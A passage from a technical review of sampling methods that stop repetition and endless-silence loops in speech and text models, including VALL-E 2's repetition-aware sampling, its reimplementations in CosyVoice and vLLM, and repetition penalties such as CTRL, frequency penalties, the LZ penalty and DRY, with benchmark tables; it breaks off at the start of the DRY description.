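Chen and colleagues compared VALL-E 2 with a version of VALL-E that they retrained on the same 50,000 hours of audiobooks. VALL-E 2 also introduced grouped code modeling, which predicts several consecutive codes at once, but the version that predicts one code at a time uses the same networks as the retrained VALL-E. These two differ only in how they sample, so comparing them fairly tests repetition-aware sampling against pure sampling.

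The LibriSpeech test used recordings of 4 to 10 seconds from 40 speakers. In one condition, the model heard the first three seconds of a recording and continued it. In the other, it heard a different recording of the same speaker. VCTK used voice samples of three lengths. These are the word error rates with one code per step:

| Test | Recorded speech | VALL-E, one attempt | VALL-E 2, one attempt | VALL-E, best of five | VALL-E 2, best of five |
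|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, continuation | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| LibriSpeech, separate sample | 1.6% | 3.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| VCTK, 3-second sample | 0.3% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| VCTK, 5-second sample | 0.3% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| VCTK, 10-second sample | 0.3% | 5.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

With one attempt per sentence, repetition-aware sampling made fewer errors in every test, and about half as many on LibriSpeech when the voice sample was separate. The improvement in the continuation test looks smaller partly because Chen and colleagues scored the whole utterance, including the three seconds of real speech at the start.

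The advantage almost disappeared when the researchers generated five versions with each system and kept the best. They chose mainly by word error rate, which makes both systems look better, and used speaker similarity to rule out versions in the wrong voice. Repetition-aware sampling therefore mainly makes the first attempt more reliable, which avoids generating the other four and running a speech recognizer on all five.

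Other automatic scores changed little. On LibriSpeech, the similarity between the generated voice and the sample rose from 0.773 to 0.782 in the continuation test and from 0.633 to 0.643 when the sample came from a separate recording. The predicted listener rating of audio quality rose by at most 0.005 on a five-point scale.

### How low can top-p go?

Most of the improvement seems to come from using a small top-p, which the redraw makes possible. Chen and colleagues compared results at different top-p values and found that repetition-aware sampling made decoding more stable at every group size, allowing them to lower top-p even to 0. They found that very small values caused far fewer errors than large ones, and called this the key to matching or beating the error rate of recorded speech.

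Without the redraw, VALL-E shows the opposite pattern. *ELLA-V* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured VALL-E's word error rate at several top-p values, and the share of outputs still running at twice the length of the original recording. The paper calls this infinite silence, although it could also include endless noise.

| Top-p | Word error rate | Infinite silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure sampling) | 5.5% | 0.0% |
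| 0.99 | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 11.0% | 19.1% |
| 0.9 | 20.9% | 41.4% |
| 0.7 | 37.7% | 76.8% |
| 0.4 | 46.6% | 84.4% |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 49.3% | 87.3% |

Nearly a fifth of VALL-E's outputs got stuck in endless silence at top-p 0.95, a setting that hardly ever caused loops in GPT-2. Top-p 0.99 reduced errors a little, so removing the tail can help, but any stronger truncation made the output much worse. The values that worked best for VALL-E 2 would have been almost unusable in Song and colleagues' VALL-E. The results are not directly comparable, since Song and colleagues trained on 960 hours of speech, compared with 50,000 for VALL-E 2.

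The table also suggests that the redraw can end most of these silences. When top-p keeps a single silence code and that code fails the check, the redraw is the same as pure sampling, which never produced infinite silence in this test. So the silence codes probably did not hold 99.9% of the probability for long, at least in the contexts that pure sampling produced. Greedy decoding, however, could lead the model into silences that are harder to leave.

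### An unclear choice of top-p

Chen and colleagues write that they selected top-p from nine values between 0 and 0.8, but they don't explain how they chose. They may have used one value throughout, a different one for each test, or whichever scored best on the test sentences. Choosing the best of nine results on the test data would make the new sampler look better than it is, because VALL-E's pure sampling had no such setting to tune.

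A lucky choice among nine settings is unlikely to explain the whole improvement on LibriSpeech, because the drop from 3.1% to 1.5% means about 320 fewer wrong words. The test contains 2.2 hours of speech, or roughly 20,000 words at a normal reading pace.

The VCTK results are less secure. Chen and colleagues ran a second set of tests in which they removed parts of the model's input, and they included the complete model for comparison. It had one code per step and one attempt per sentence, as in the main results, but its error rates were different:

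| Test | VALL-E 2, main results | VALL-E 2, second set | VALL-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, continuation | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| LibriSpeech, separate sample | 1.5% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| VCTK, 3-second sample | 0.9% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| VCTK, 5-second sample | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| VCTK, 10-second sample | 3.3% | 4.1% | 5.8% |

With the three-second VCTK sample, VALL-E 2 does no better than VALL-E in the second set. The test had only 108 sentences, so if each had about eight words, the two error rates for VALL-E 2 correspond to roughly 8 and 22 wrong words. Different random draws could explain much of that gap, and a different top-p could explain some of it. Repetition-aware sampling still does better in both sets on the other four tests.

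### Listening tests

Twenty native speakers of American English also rated the speech. They scored how closely each voice matched the sample on a scale of 1 to 5. They compared its naturalness with that of a real recording on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means equally natural. The LibriSpeech test had 40 sentences and the VCTK test had 60. The table shows VALL-E 2 with one code per step:

| Test | Similarity: recorded speech | Similarity: VALL-E | Similarity: VALL-E 2 | Naturalness: VALL-E | Naturalness: VALL-E 2 |
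|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 4.13 | 4.45 | 4.61 | −0.27 | 0.03 |
| VCTK, 3-second sample | 4.47 | 4.32 | 4.42 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| VCTK, 5-second sample | 4.53 | 4.05 | 4.28 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| VCTK, 10-second sample | 4.74 | 3.50 | 3.95 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Listeners rated VALL-E 2 as closer to the sample than VALL-E in all four tests. On LibriSpeech, they rated both systems above a real recording of the same person. This does not make the imitations more authentic, because the models imitate the sample they receive and a person can sound different from one recording to the next.

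The naturalness ratings support the new sampler mainly on LibriSpeech. On VCTK, listeners already rated VALL-E slightly above real recordings, and with the five-second sample they rated it higher than VALL-E 2.

Chen and colleagues concluded that VALL-E 2 had reached "human parity", meaning it scored at least as well as recorded speech on accuracy, naturalness and similarity. They limited this claim to the two datasets, and even there it depends on the conditions. On VCTK, the one-code version made more errors than recorded speech in single attempts and was rated lower on similarity with all three sample lengths.

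Predicting the codes in groups of two raised the similarity rating with the ten-second VCTK sample from 3.95 to 4.26, but it lowered the naturalness rating on LibriSpeech from 0.03 to −0.17. The grouped versions still check each code for repetition. The model computes the probabilities for a whole group at once, but the sampler draws the codes in order so that each can count toward the next one's repetition ratio.

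### Does it help with repetitive sentences?

Chen and colleagues also reported that VALL-E 2 always produced stable, high-quality speech for difficult sentences, including ones with many repeated phrases, but they gave no error rates for these sentences. Microsoft's demonstration page, *VALL-E Family*, has recordings of eight of them. Most are tongue twisters or lists such as "F one F two F four". Two contain long runs of repetition, one with the word "mark" five times in a row and the other with "belongs to" and "the beauty of" five times each.

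Five copies may be too few to reveal the problem. When Borodin and colleagues tested other speech models, repeated sentences were no harder than their controls with up to four copies, but much harder with six or more (they did not test five).

Nor could they test VALL-E 2 itself, which Microsoft has described as a research project with no plans for public access. They instead wrote their own version of repetition-aware sampling from the published description and added it to Qwen3-TTS-0.6B. First they set the threshold so high that the redraw never happened, and confirmed that the output was identical to the model's normal output. They then tried the published settings, and also top-p 0. The table covers sentences with six or more copies of a word:

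| Sampling | Repeated words exactly right | Gap to controls, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw switched off | 7.9% | 92.1 | 86.5 to 97.8 |
| Published settings | 5.7% | 94.3 | 89.7 to 98.9 |
| Redraw with top-p 0 | 12.4% | 87.6 | 80.9 to 94.4 |

The method made no clear difference. Each version produced about 90 repeated sentences, so these percentages amount to roughly 7, 5 and 11 correct ones. Before the test, Borodin and colleagues decided to count the method as a remedy only if it reduced the gap to 33.4 points or less.

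With the published settings, the check failed and triggered a redraw on 48.8% of the steps in repeated sentences, compared with 10.8% in the controls, so a lack of redraws did not cause the failure. A redraw gives the model no information about how many copies it has already spoken. All of the controls were still exactly right, so the redraws did not damage ordinary speech enough to cause miscounts.

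The redraw rate is also high because Qwen3-TTS-0.6B uses fewer codes per word than VALL-E 2. It used a median of 53 codes for sentences with four copies of a word, or about four codes per word. A ten-step window therefore spans two or three words, and correctly repeating a word can bring the same codes back within the window. In VALL-E 2, the window covers only about a third of a word, so the sampler would be less likely to react to repeated words, whether or not the repetition was correct.

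Borodin and colleagues also note that they tested only one model at two top-p settings, and that their code may differ from the original. Because the repetition ratio was ambiguous, they chose the reading they considered more favorable to the method, and concluded that the other reading would not change the result.

Their experiment tests whether the sampler helps a model count, while Chen and colleagues designed it to prevent endless loops. Qwen3-TTS-0.6B was also unlikely to show that benefit, since none of its greedy outputs in an earlier test had reached the length limit. The result therefore does not contradict the lower error rates on ordinary sentences, but it makes the sampler an unlikely explanation for VALL-E 2's reported stability on repetitive ones. Only a test of VALL-E 2 with longer runs of repetition could show whether that stability holds beyond five copies. If it does, it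 probably comes from the model or its training.

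## What else have speech systems tried?

Several released speech systems use repetition-aware sampling, though not always as Chen and colleagues described it. Other researchers have changed how the sampler scores codes, or have tied the codes to positions in the text so that the speech stays aligned with it.

### Repetition-aware sampling in released systems

CosyVoice, Alibaba's family of open speech models, adopted the method in August 2024, two months after the VALL-E 2 paper. The CosyVoice code by Lyu and Zhou uses top-p 0.8, a window of ten codes and a threshold of 0.1. It also limits the first draw to the 25 most probable codes. CosyVoice 2 produces 25 codes per second, so its window covers 0.4 seconds of speech, three times as long as VALL-E 2's window.

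The *GLM-TTS Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained on 100,000 hours of speech. BeatSeat, a contributor who added GLM-TTS to the vLLM project's software for running models, lists the same four settings for it.

The CosyVoice code counts a token's earlier occurrences in the window and redraws if the count is at least 10 × 0.1, so one earlier occurrence is enough. vLLM uses the same test for CosyVoice 3 and GLM-TTS. The test agrees with the literal reading of the VALL-E 2 formula.

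The two programs differ in how they redraw. vLLM draws from the model's full distribution, as Chen and colleagues did. Lyu and Zhou first set the repeated code's probability to zero, in a revision labeled "fix ras". The table shows the effect on the four-token example, with top-p 0.9 and A over-repeated:

| Redraw | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the full distribution | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
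| With the repeated code removed | 0 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Removing the code prevents a loop of one code, but it also makes improbable codes more likely. D's probability rises above the 0.08 it had under pure sampling, which increases the risk of drift. A silence made of two codes can still continue, because the redraw excludes only the code that failed the check. If the two codes have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 and both are in the window, the silence has about a 90% chance of continuing at each step, compared with 95% when the redraw uses the full distribution.

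Removing the repeated code can also cut speech short. In the earlier silence example, where the silence code has probability 0.95 and the end token 0.04, a redraw from the full distribution ends the utterance 4% of the time, but removing the silence code first raises this to 80%. A comment in the vLLM source cites this as the reason for not removing the code in GLM-TTS, where the risk is greatest just after the utterance reaches its minimum length and the end token becomes available.

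A smaller difference affects the first draw. Lyu and Zhou's CosyVoice code compares the codes' original probabilities with the top-p threshold. Contrary to a comment in its code, vLLM first rescales the 25 most probable codes to add up to 1. If those codes hold 0.70 of the probability and the leading one has 0.57, CosyVoice keeps all 25. In vLLM, the leading code rises to 0.81, which passes the threshold, so it is the only one left. The same published settings can therefore cause a lock in vLLM but not in CosyVoice, leaving the redraw to break it.

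### Remembering the codes that nearly won

*MSpoofTTS*, which objected that counting repetitions may suppress good codes, proposes entropy-aware sampling instead. This method lowers a code's score if the code recently ranked near the top, even if the sampler did not choose it. Each step works as follows:

1. The sampler looks up each code in a memory of recent candidates, which records their rank r and their age a in steps.
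2. It subtracts a penalty from the code's score. The penalty is larger for codes that ranked higher or appeared more recently.
3. It draws a code by top-p from the adjusted scores.
4. It adds the three highest-scoring codes and the drawn code to the memory, and deletes entries more than 15 steps old.

The penalty for code j is

$$\pi(j) = \min\left(\gamma,\ \sum \frac{\alpha\,\beta^{a}}{1+r}\right)$$

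where the sum covers every entry for j in the memory. The settings are α = 0.2, β = 0.7 and γ = 0.8, and ranks start at 1. A code that came first at every recent step therefore has a penalty of 0.1 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + …), which cannot exceed 0.33. The cap of 0.8 never takes effect.

The maximum penalty is too low to end a silence when the model gives the silence code a high probability. The published algorithm subtracts the penalty from probabilities, so a silence code at 0.95 would drop to 0.62, while all other codes together have at most 0.05. After rescaling, the silence code would still have at least 92% of the probability, and top-p sampling at 0.8 would keep only that code. Subtracting the penalty from logits instead would give nearly the same result. By contrast, repetition-aware sampling would leave this silence after 20 steps on average.

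The measured results are better than this calculation might suggest, probably because most errors in ordinary speech are not endless silences. *MSpoofTTS* tested the method on NeuTTS, an open speech model, using two collections of audiobook recordings and a set of tongue twisters. These are the word error rates:

| Sampling | LibriSpeech | LibriTTS | Tongue twisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 50 | 6.9% | 7.2% | 16.5% |
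| Repetition-aware | 6.4% | 6.6% | 15.7% |
| Entropy-aware | 5.8% | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| Repetition-aware, with detectors | 5.9% | 6.3% | 17.0% |
| Entropy-aware, with detectors | 5.3% | 6.3% | 15.3% |

Repetition-aware sampling beat plain top-k on all three sets, which is some evidence that it helps outside VALL-E 2. Entropy-aware sampling beat repetition-aware sampling on two of them and did slightly worse on LibriTTS. The experiment did not measure how often counting suppresses good codes, so these results don't show that it does. Entropy-aware sampling also used top-p 0.8, unlike the top-k baseline, so stricter truncation may explain part of its advantage over that baseline.

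The last two rows add detectors, small networks trained to tell real code sequences from generated ones. The system generates eight continuations of 10 codes, keeps the five that the detector scores as most real, extends them to 25 codes, keeps three, extends those to 50 and chooses one. It therefore generates 230 codes for every 50 it uses. The detectors improved accuracy on audiobooks but made it worse on tongue twisters. They score how closely codes resemble natural speech, which can still contain the wrong words. The first selection is also unreliable, since the detector for 10-code sequences scored only 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

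A simpler penalty also reduced silence in another model. *MELD* (Yeh, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) subtracted 1 from the scores of recently sampled codes. Without the penalty, the word error rate rose from 2.4% to 3.1%, and the number of missing words rose from 157 to 300. The generated speech grew from 129 to 137 minutes, compared with 132 for the original recordings. The numbers of wrong and added words hardly changed, so the penalty seems to have mainly prevented long pauses and omissions.

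Yeh and colleagues also found long pauses in a model that sampled from a continuous bell curve instead of a set of codes. When the curve is centered on silence, nearly every sample is silence too. A distribution over codes can favor silence and still leave some probability for a very different sound. Yeh and colleagues could not reproduce the continuous model's published results, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests why repetition-aware sampling depends on discrete codes to escape repetition.

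### Contrasting predictions with and without the text

Repetition penalties do not account for which sound the text requires. To estimate this, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech*, ran the model twice at each step, once normally and once without the text. A code that is much more probable with the text than without it is likely to match the text.

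Ordinary contrastive decoding, a method from text generation, takes the 25 most probable codes and weights each by the ratio of its probability with the text to its probability without it, $P_{\text{text}}/P_{\text{none}}$. This penalizes every code that the model would also have predicted without the text. Many of those codes are correct, because the model predicts from the preceding sound how long a vowel should last or how one sound leads into the next.

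The experience-calibrated version keeps the original probability and only ever raises it. For the 25 most probable codes, the new weight is

$$w(x) = P_{\text{text}}(x)\cdot \max\left(1,\ \frac{P_{\text{text}}(x)}{P_{\text{none}}(x)}\right)^{\alpha(1-C)}$$

where C is the total probability that the prediction without text gives to those codes, and α is normally 1. All other codes keep their original weight. The sampler rescales the weights and then applies the model's usual truncation.

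Suppose the only two leading codes are silence and the start of the next word. With the text, silence has a probability of 0.60 and the word has 0.30. Without the text, they have 0.80 and 0.05. Ordinary contrastive decoding gives them weights of 0.75 and 6, so the word gets 89% of the probability and silence gets only 11%. In the calibrated version, C is 0.85, and the word's weight rises only from 0.30 to 0.39. After rescaling, silence has 0.55 and the word has 0.36.

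Liu and colleagues added the parts one at a time in CosyVoice 2 and tested each version on a set of difficult Chinese sentences:

| Decoding | Character error rate | Voice similarity | Length in codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual sampling | 8.10% | 0.822 | 100% |
| Ordinary contrastive decoding | 8.72% | 0.738 | 66% |
| Keeping the original probability | 6.86% | 0.793 | 77% |
| Only raising probabilities | 6.43% | 0.795 | 78% |
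| Adding the factor 1 − C | 6.91% | 0.811 | 87% |

Ordinary contrastive decoding shortened the speech by a third and increased the errors. Most of the improvement came from keeping the original probability. The final version made slightly more errors than the previous one, but its voices were closer to the sample and its speech was less hurried. Its speech was still 13% shorter than usual, while the average character was only 7% shorter, so pauses probably account for much of the lost time.

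The method lowered the error rate in all four models tested, on both ordinary and difficult sentences. The rate fell most in Llasa, from 26.3% to 14.3% on the difficult set. In GLM-TTS it fell from 11.1% to 9.7%. Making CosyVoice 2 less random by lowering its temperature did not work as well. A temperature of 0.75 reduced errors on the difficult sentences to 7.3%, but raised the English word error rate from 3.0% to 4.4%. Twenty-five listeners, who could see the text, preferred the contrastive version to the usual one by 0.64 points on a scale from −3 to 3. For the two lower temperatures, the preference was close to zero.

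To see what happens when an error begins, the researchers also measured how much the text raised the log-probability of the code CosyVoice 2 chose. Just before the first wrong character, the increase averaged 1.01, compared with 1.24 before the preceding correct one. Within wrong characters, it was slightly higher than within correct ones. The text's influence therefore seems to weaken briefly and then return, by which time the context already contains the wrong sound. This fits the account of drift as one bad choice that affects later ones, although the researchers located the errors only approximately, from a speech recognizer's timestamps.

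In an established silence, the model is likely to predict more silence with or without the text, so C is close to 1 and the correction nearly disappears. If C is 0.99, a code that the text makes 30 times more probable has its weight raised by only about 3%. The method is therefore better suited to preventing the first error than to ending a loop. It also needs a second prediction at every step, unlike repetition-aware sampling.

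### Tying speech to a position in the text

A more direct way to keep the model from losing track of its position in the text is to make it record that position. Some successors of VALL-E do this with phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. ELLA-V, by Song and colleagues, inserts phoneme tokens among the codec codes. RALL-E predicts the pitch and duration of the phonemes before it generates the codes.

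*VALL-E R* (Han, Zhou et al., 2024) has the model predict a phoneme along with each code. During generation, a pointer marks the current phoneme in the text. At each step the pointer either stays or moves to the next phoneme, with probabilities set by the model's prediction. Speech ends once the pointer has passed every phoneme. Because the pointer can't skip ahead or go back, the model can't omit or repeat a word as long as the sound matches the marked phoneme.

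They compared the systems after training them on the same 960 hours of speech. The times are for generating ten seconds of audio:

| System | Word error rate, continuation | Word error rate, separate sample | Autoregressive steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | 2.37% | 5.48% | 750 | 10.3 s |
| ELLA-V | 2.10% | 7.15% | about 960 | 15.8 s |
| RALL-E | not tested | not tested | about 855 | 12.3 s |
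| VALL-E R | 1.58% | 3.18% | 375 | 3.7 s |

ELLA-V made fewer errors than VALL-E when the model continued a recording, but more when the voice sample was a separate sentence. It was also slower because it adds phonemes to the sequence. VALL-E R was more accurate in both tests, and in the continuation test it matched the 1.62% error rate of real speech that had passed through the codec. It needs half as many steps because it uses one first code for every two time steps. A version without this change had an error rate of 1.65%, so the change does not explain the gain in accuracy.

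VALL-E R also stayed accurate when Han and colleagues lowered top-p, while VALL-E produced endless silence. The difference comes from the pointer, which is moved by a separate random draw. Top-p limits only the choice of codes, so a small top-p cannot hold the pointer in place. The model could still linger on a phoneme if it assigned a very high probability to staying there. A phoneme lasts between three and four steps on average.

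When Chen and colleagues introduced VALL-E 2, they objected that such methods add errors and complexity through alignment. VALL-E R does add complexity. It needs a separate program to label every moment of its training speech with a phoneme, and the speech model has to learn from those labels, including any mistakes, whereas repetition-aware sampling works on an existing model. But the labels were evidently good enough to reduce errors substantially. VALL-E R made 33% fewer errors than the same project's version of VALL-E in the continuation test and 42% fewer with a separate sample. For VALL-E 2 with one code per step, the reductions were about 30% and 52%. The two projects used very different amounts of training data, so these figures show only that the gains are of similar size.

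Alignment may also help with repeated words. If a sentence contains "very" twelve times, the pointer has to pass through all twelve copies, so the model doesn't have to count them. Borodin and colleagues found that a parallel system with a duration for each unit of text handled repeated words much better than the other systems they tested, but they did not test VALL-E R.

### Adjusting the temperature

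Some projects leave the sampling rule alone and look for the right amount of randomness. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SLM-SS*, built a model that separates the voices of people talking at the same time by generating codec codes for each speaker. They tested five temperatures:

| Temperature | Word error rate | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.1% | 38.9 |
| 0.9 | 10.2% | 73.1 |
| 1.0 | 7.2% | 91.7 |
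| 1.1 | 9.7% | 77.8 |
| 1.5 | 64.6% | 54.2 |

Errors increased in both directions, as expected from the trade-off between loops and drift, but the size of the difference is surprising for a change of 0.1. The system also used beam search with 20 candidates and blocked repeated sequences of codes to prevent infinite repetition, so the table does not isolate the effect of temperature on sampling. Li and colleagues concluded that the model needs no tuning because the default of 1.0 worked best.

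Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026) used higher temperatures in *GSLM2*. Their models continue a recording without any text, and the researchers judged transcripts of the continuations partly by perplexity, on which repetitive output scores well. To compare the models fairly, they set each one's temperature so that its transcripts repeated single words and pairs of words about as often as real speech. These temperatures were 1.31 to 1.59 for the speech models and about 1.2 for text models trained on transcripts. At a temperature of 1 and the same top-p setting, all of the models would presumably have repeated themselves more than people do.

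The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A separated voice has to match what the person said, so every unlikely code risks an error, while a free continuation has many acceptable versions. The target of matching human repetition also applies to the average output, so a model could meet it even if a few of its outputs loop.

Higuchi and colleagues' method for handling sustained sounds is more directly relevant to silence. Before training, they merge consecutive identical units into one, and a separate network later predicts how long each unit should last. In their models with a single sequence of units, the training data therefore never contains the same unit twice in a row. The network can predict a duration of at most one second, so the model must keep producing new units during a longer silence.

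## Which repetition penalties can break a loop, and what do they cost?

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that would repeat earlier text. Only a penalty that keeps growing while a loop lasts is certain to end it, but strong penalties also suppress necessary repetition. A penalty can make the loop's next token less likely than it was under the model, whereas repetition-aware sampling in a locked loop only restores the model's own probabilities.

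### Dividing the logits

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, introduced the multiplicative penalty because they wanted reliable answers to factual questions. A good model gives Canberra most of the probability as the capital of Australia, but sampling will sometimes pick Melbourne or Sydney. Greedy decoding avoids this mistake but tends to repeat itself. They therefore decoded greedily and divided the logit of every token that had already appeared by a constant θ:

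$$P(v) \propto \exp\left(\frac{u_v}{t\,I_v}\right), \qquad I_v = \begin{cases}\theta & \text{if } v \text{ has appeared}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

"CTRL: A Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation" found that a penalty θ of about 1.2 worked well. In the four-token example, where the logits are 2.00, 1.21, 0.48 and 0.07, dividing A's logit by 1.2 lowers it from 2.00 to 1.67 and lowers A's probability from 0.55 to 0.47.

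Dividing a negative logit by θ, as the original formula does, moves it closer to zero and makes the token more likely. Most software therefore divides positive logits by θ and multiplies negative ones. Hollows (2026) points out in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* that this fix still relies on the logits' signs, which are arbitrary because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities. If all four logits in the example were 10 higher, A would still have a probability of 0.55 before the penalty, but θ = 1.2 would lower its logit by 2 instead of 0.33, and its probability would fall to 0.14.

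Hollows tested this by generating text from five models at θ = 1.3, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. Between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed between the two versions, depending on the model. These figures are high partly because two texts rarely match again once they differ, and in four of the models the first difference typically came within ten tokens. The same θ can therefore penalize repetition mildly in one model and severely in another.

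The penalty can also damage text whose format requires repetition. JSON, a common format for structured data, uses the same braces, commas and quotation marks throughout. If a closing brace has a logit of 20 and the best alternative, which has not appeared yet, has 16, the brace has about 98% of the probability. But θ = 1.3 lowers the brace's logit to 15.4, and greedy decoding picks the wrong token. At θ = 1.1 the logit falls only to 18.2, so the brace still ranks first.

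In Hollows' test on 200 real JSON formats, 97% of the outputs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were valid without a repetition penalty, 95.5% with a penalty of θ = 1.1 and 23% with θ = 1.3. In llama.cpp, 29% were valid at θ = 1.3, and limiting the penalty to the last 64 tokens reduced this to 12%. The penalty then still applies to the punctuation but no longer to many of its alternatives.

Applying the penalty to log-probabilities instead of raw logits solves the problem of the arbitrary zero. It also brought JSON validity at θ = 1.3 back to 97%. But this version has little effect inside a loop, because it replaces each penalized token's probability P with P^θ before rescaling. A token at 0.99 drops only to 0.987 at θ = 1.3. If the next most likely token had a probability of 0.005 and no penalty, θ would have to exceed 500 before greedy decoding chose it.

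### Presence and frequency penalties

Two other common penalties subtract from the logit. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide combines them in one formula:

$$u'_v = u_v - \alpha_f\,c_v - \alpha_p\,\mathbb{1}(c_v > 0)$$

Here $c_v$ is the number of times the model has already produced token v. The presence penalty $\alpha_p$ applies once if the token has appeared at all, while the frequency penalty $\alpha_f$ applies once for each appearance. The guide recommends values of about 0.1 to 1 and warns that values up to 2 can noticeably reduce quality. Because both penalties are subtracted from the logits, adding a constant to every logit does not change their effect.

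In the four-token example, a presence penalty of 1 lowers the probability of A from 0.55 to 0.31 after its first use, and further uses don't lower it any more. A frequency penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 0.43 after one use and to 0.14 after four.

This growth helps break loops but harms long texts. A chain of reasoning with 300 commas would lower the comma's logit by 30 at a frequency penalty of only 0.1. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) report in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that QwQ-32B, with a frequency penalty of 0.3, repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then switched to another and repeated that. At the worst settings tested, 60% of its answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ended in this kind of breakdown. With the multiplicative penalty, the worst figure was 87%, so a strong penalty can cause more repetition than it prevents.

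### Bounded and growing penalties

Chen and Wang divide penalties by whether the deduction for the loop's next token has a ceiling. Top-p locks a position when the continuation probability q reaches p. Subtracting D from the loop token's logit lowers its log-odds by at most D, so the lock remains whenever

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - D \ge \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With top-p 0.9, a penalty ceiling of 1 logit raises the lock threshold from 0.9 to 0.961, and ceilings of 2 and 3 logits raise it to 0.985 and 0.9945. These ceilings are often too low, because the typical token in a long-running loop had log-odds between 6 and 18, depending on the model. Unlocking it would take a deduction of roughly 4 to 16 logits.

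A growing penalty eventually exceeds any fixed preference for the loop. But it also lowers the logits of other words that have already appeared, so the guarantee depends on the words that have not. Let r be their total probability. No position stays locked under a frequency penalty α after n copies of the loop if

$$n > \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\ln\frac{q}{r} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

For q = 0.999, r = 0.0005 and top-p 0.9, the expression in brackets is 5.4. A penalty of 0.5 would therefore end the lock within 11 copies, and a penalty of 0.1 within 55.

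The frequency penalty keeps growing as a loop repeats only if it counts tokens over the whole context. By default, llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens. Each token of a 24-token loop can occur at most three times in that window, so a penalty of 0.5 cannot exceed 1.5 logits. If the loop is longer than 64 tokens, the previous copy of a token may fall outside the window, and the token then gets no penalty.

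Chen and Wang tested these predictions on the repeated sentences and other spans from their lock measurements. The table shows the share that top-p 0.9 still locked at the end:

| Penalty | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% |
| Presence, 1.0 | 99% | 95% | 77% | 19% |
| Frequency, 0.5, last 64 tokens | 99% | 95% | 56% | 15% |
| Multiplicative, 1.1, last 64 tokens | 99% | 53% | 47% | 7% |
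| Stronger multiplicative, last 64 tokens | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Frequency, whole context | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A bounded penalty can thus be enough for a model with a weak preference for loops, such as Gemma-2-2B, but almost useless for Qwen3-8B. With the full frequency penalty, nothing was still locked at the end, though in Qwen3-8B some locks formed as late as the 86th copy before the penalty grew large enough to break them.

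The same penalty worked less well when the models wrote freely. In Chen and Wang's test on structured text, a frequency penalty of 0.1 over the last 4,096 tokens cut the number of Llama-3.1-8B outputs that looped until the 3,000-token limit from 54 to 7 out of 360. But the penalty ended loops without preventing them, and the number of outputs that contained any loop rose from 58 to 85. It also discouraged words that the lists needed, and the share of requested items in the outputs fell from 66% to 43%.

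### Penalizing sequences instead of tokens

Penalties do less damage to common words if they apply only when a whole sequence repeats. The strictest version, n-gram blocking, forbids any token that would complete a sequence of n tokens already in the text. With n = 4, a loop of four or more tokens can't get past the third token of its second copy, however probable the next token is, but a four-token name can't appear twice either.

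In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) found that blocking reduced Llama-3-70B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 92.1% to 81.2%. Its accuracy on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, fell from 79.2% to 71.4%.

Ginart and colleagues designed a gentler penalty around LZ77, a compression method that replaces repeated text with a pointer to an earlier copy. Their LZ penalty estimates how many bits each candidate token would add to the compressed text, and favors tokens that would add more. The adjustment is

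$$\Delta(v) = \begin{cases} \log_2 |V| & \text{if } v \text{ is not in the recent text}\\ \log_2 \delta & \text{if } v \text{ last appeared } \delta \text{ tokens back}\\ \log_2\left(1+\frac{d-l-1}{l\,d}\right)-1 & \text{if } v \text{ extends a match}\end{cases}$$

In the last case, the latest l tokens match a span d tokens back. |V| is the vocabulary size, and the recent text covers 512 tokens. The sampler adds 0.15Δ to the logit.

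For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, Δ ranges from about −1 to +17. The penalty is therefore bounded, and the largest difference it can make between a token that extends a match and a new one is 0.15 × 18, or 2.7 logits. At the top-p of 0.95 used in the tests, a position would still lock once the continuation probability reached about 0.996.

The LZ penalty almost eliminated runaway repetition in QwQ-32B and in a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It worked even with greedy decoding and did not reduce accuracy on AIME or GPQA. The best multiplicative penalty still left up to about 4% of answers looping at low temperatures. The LZ penalty may succeed by steering the text away from a loop in the first few copies, before the model becomes nearly certain of the next token. The range of usable strengths looks narrow, however, since Ginart and colleagues found that 0.1 was sometimes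 too weak and 0.2 sometimes too strong.

The penalty depends little on the length of the match. If the earlier copy is 100 tokens back, the penalty for extending a ten-token match is only 0.13 logits larger than for extending a one-token match.

### How DRY works

DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", makes the length of the match the main factor. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and llama.cpp and several other programs for running open models have adopted it. At each step, the sampler does the following:

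1. It finds earlier places in the text that match the most recent tokens.
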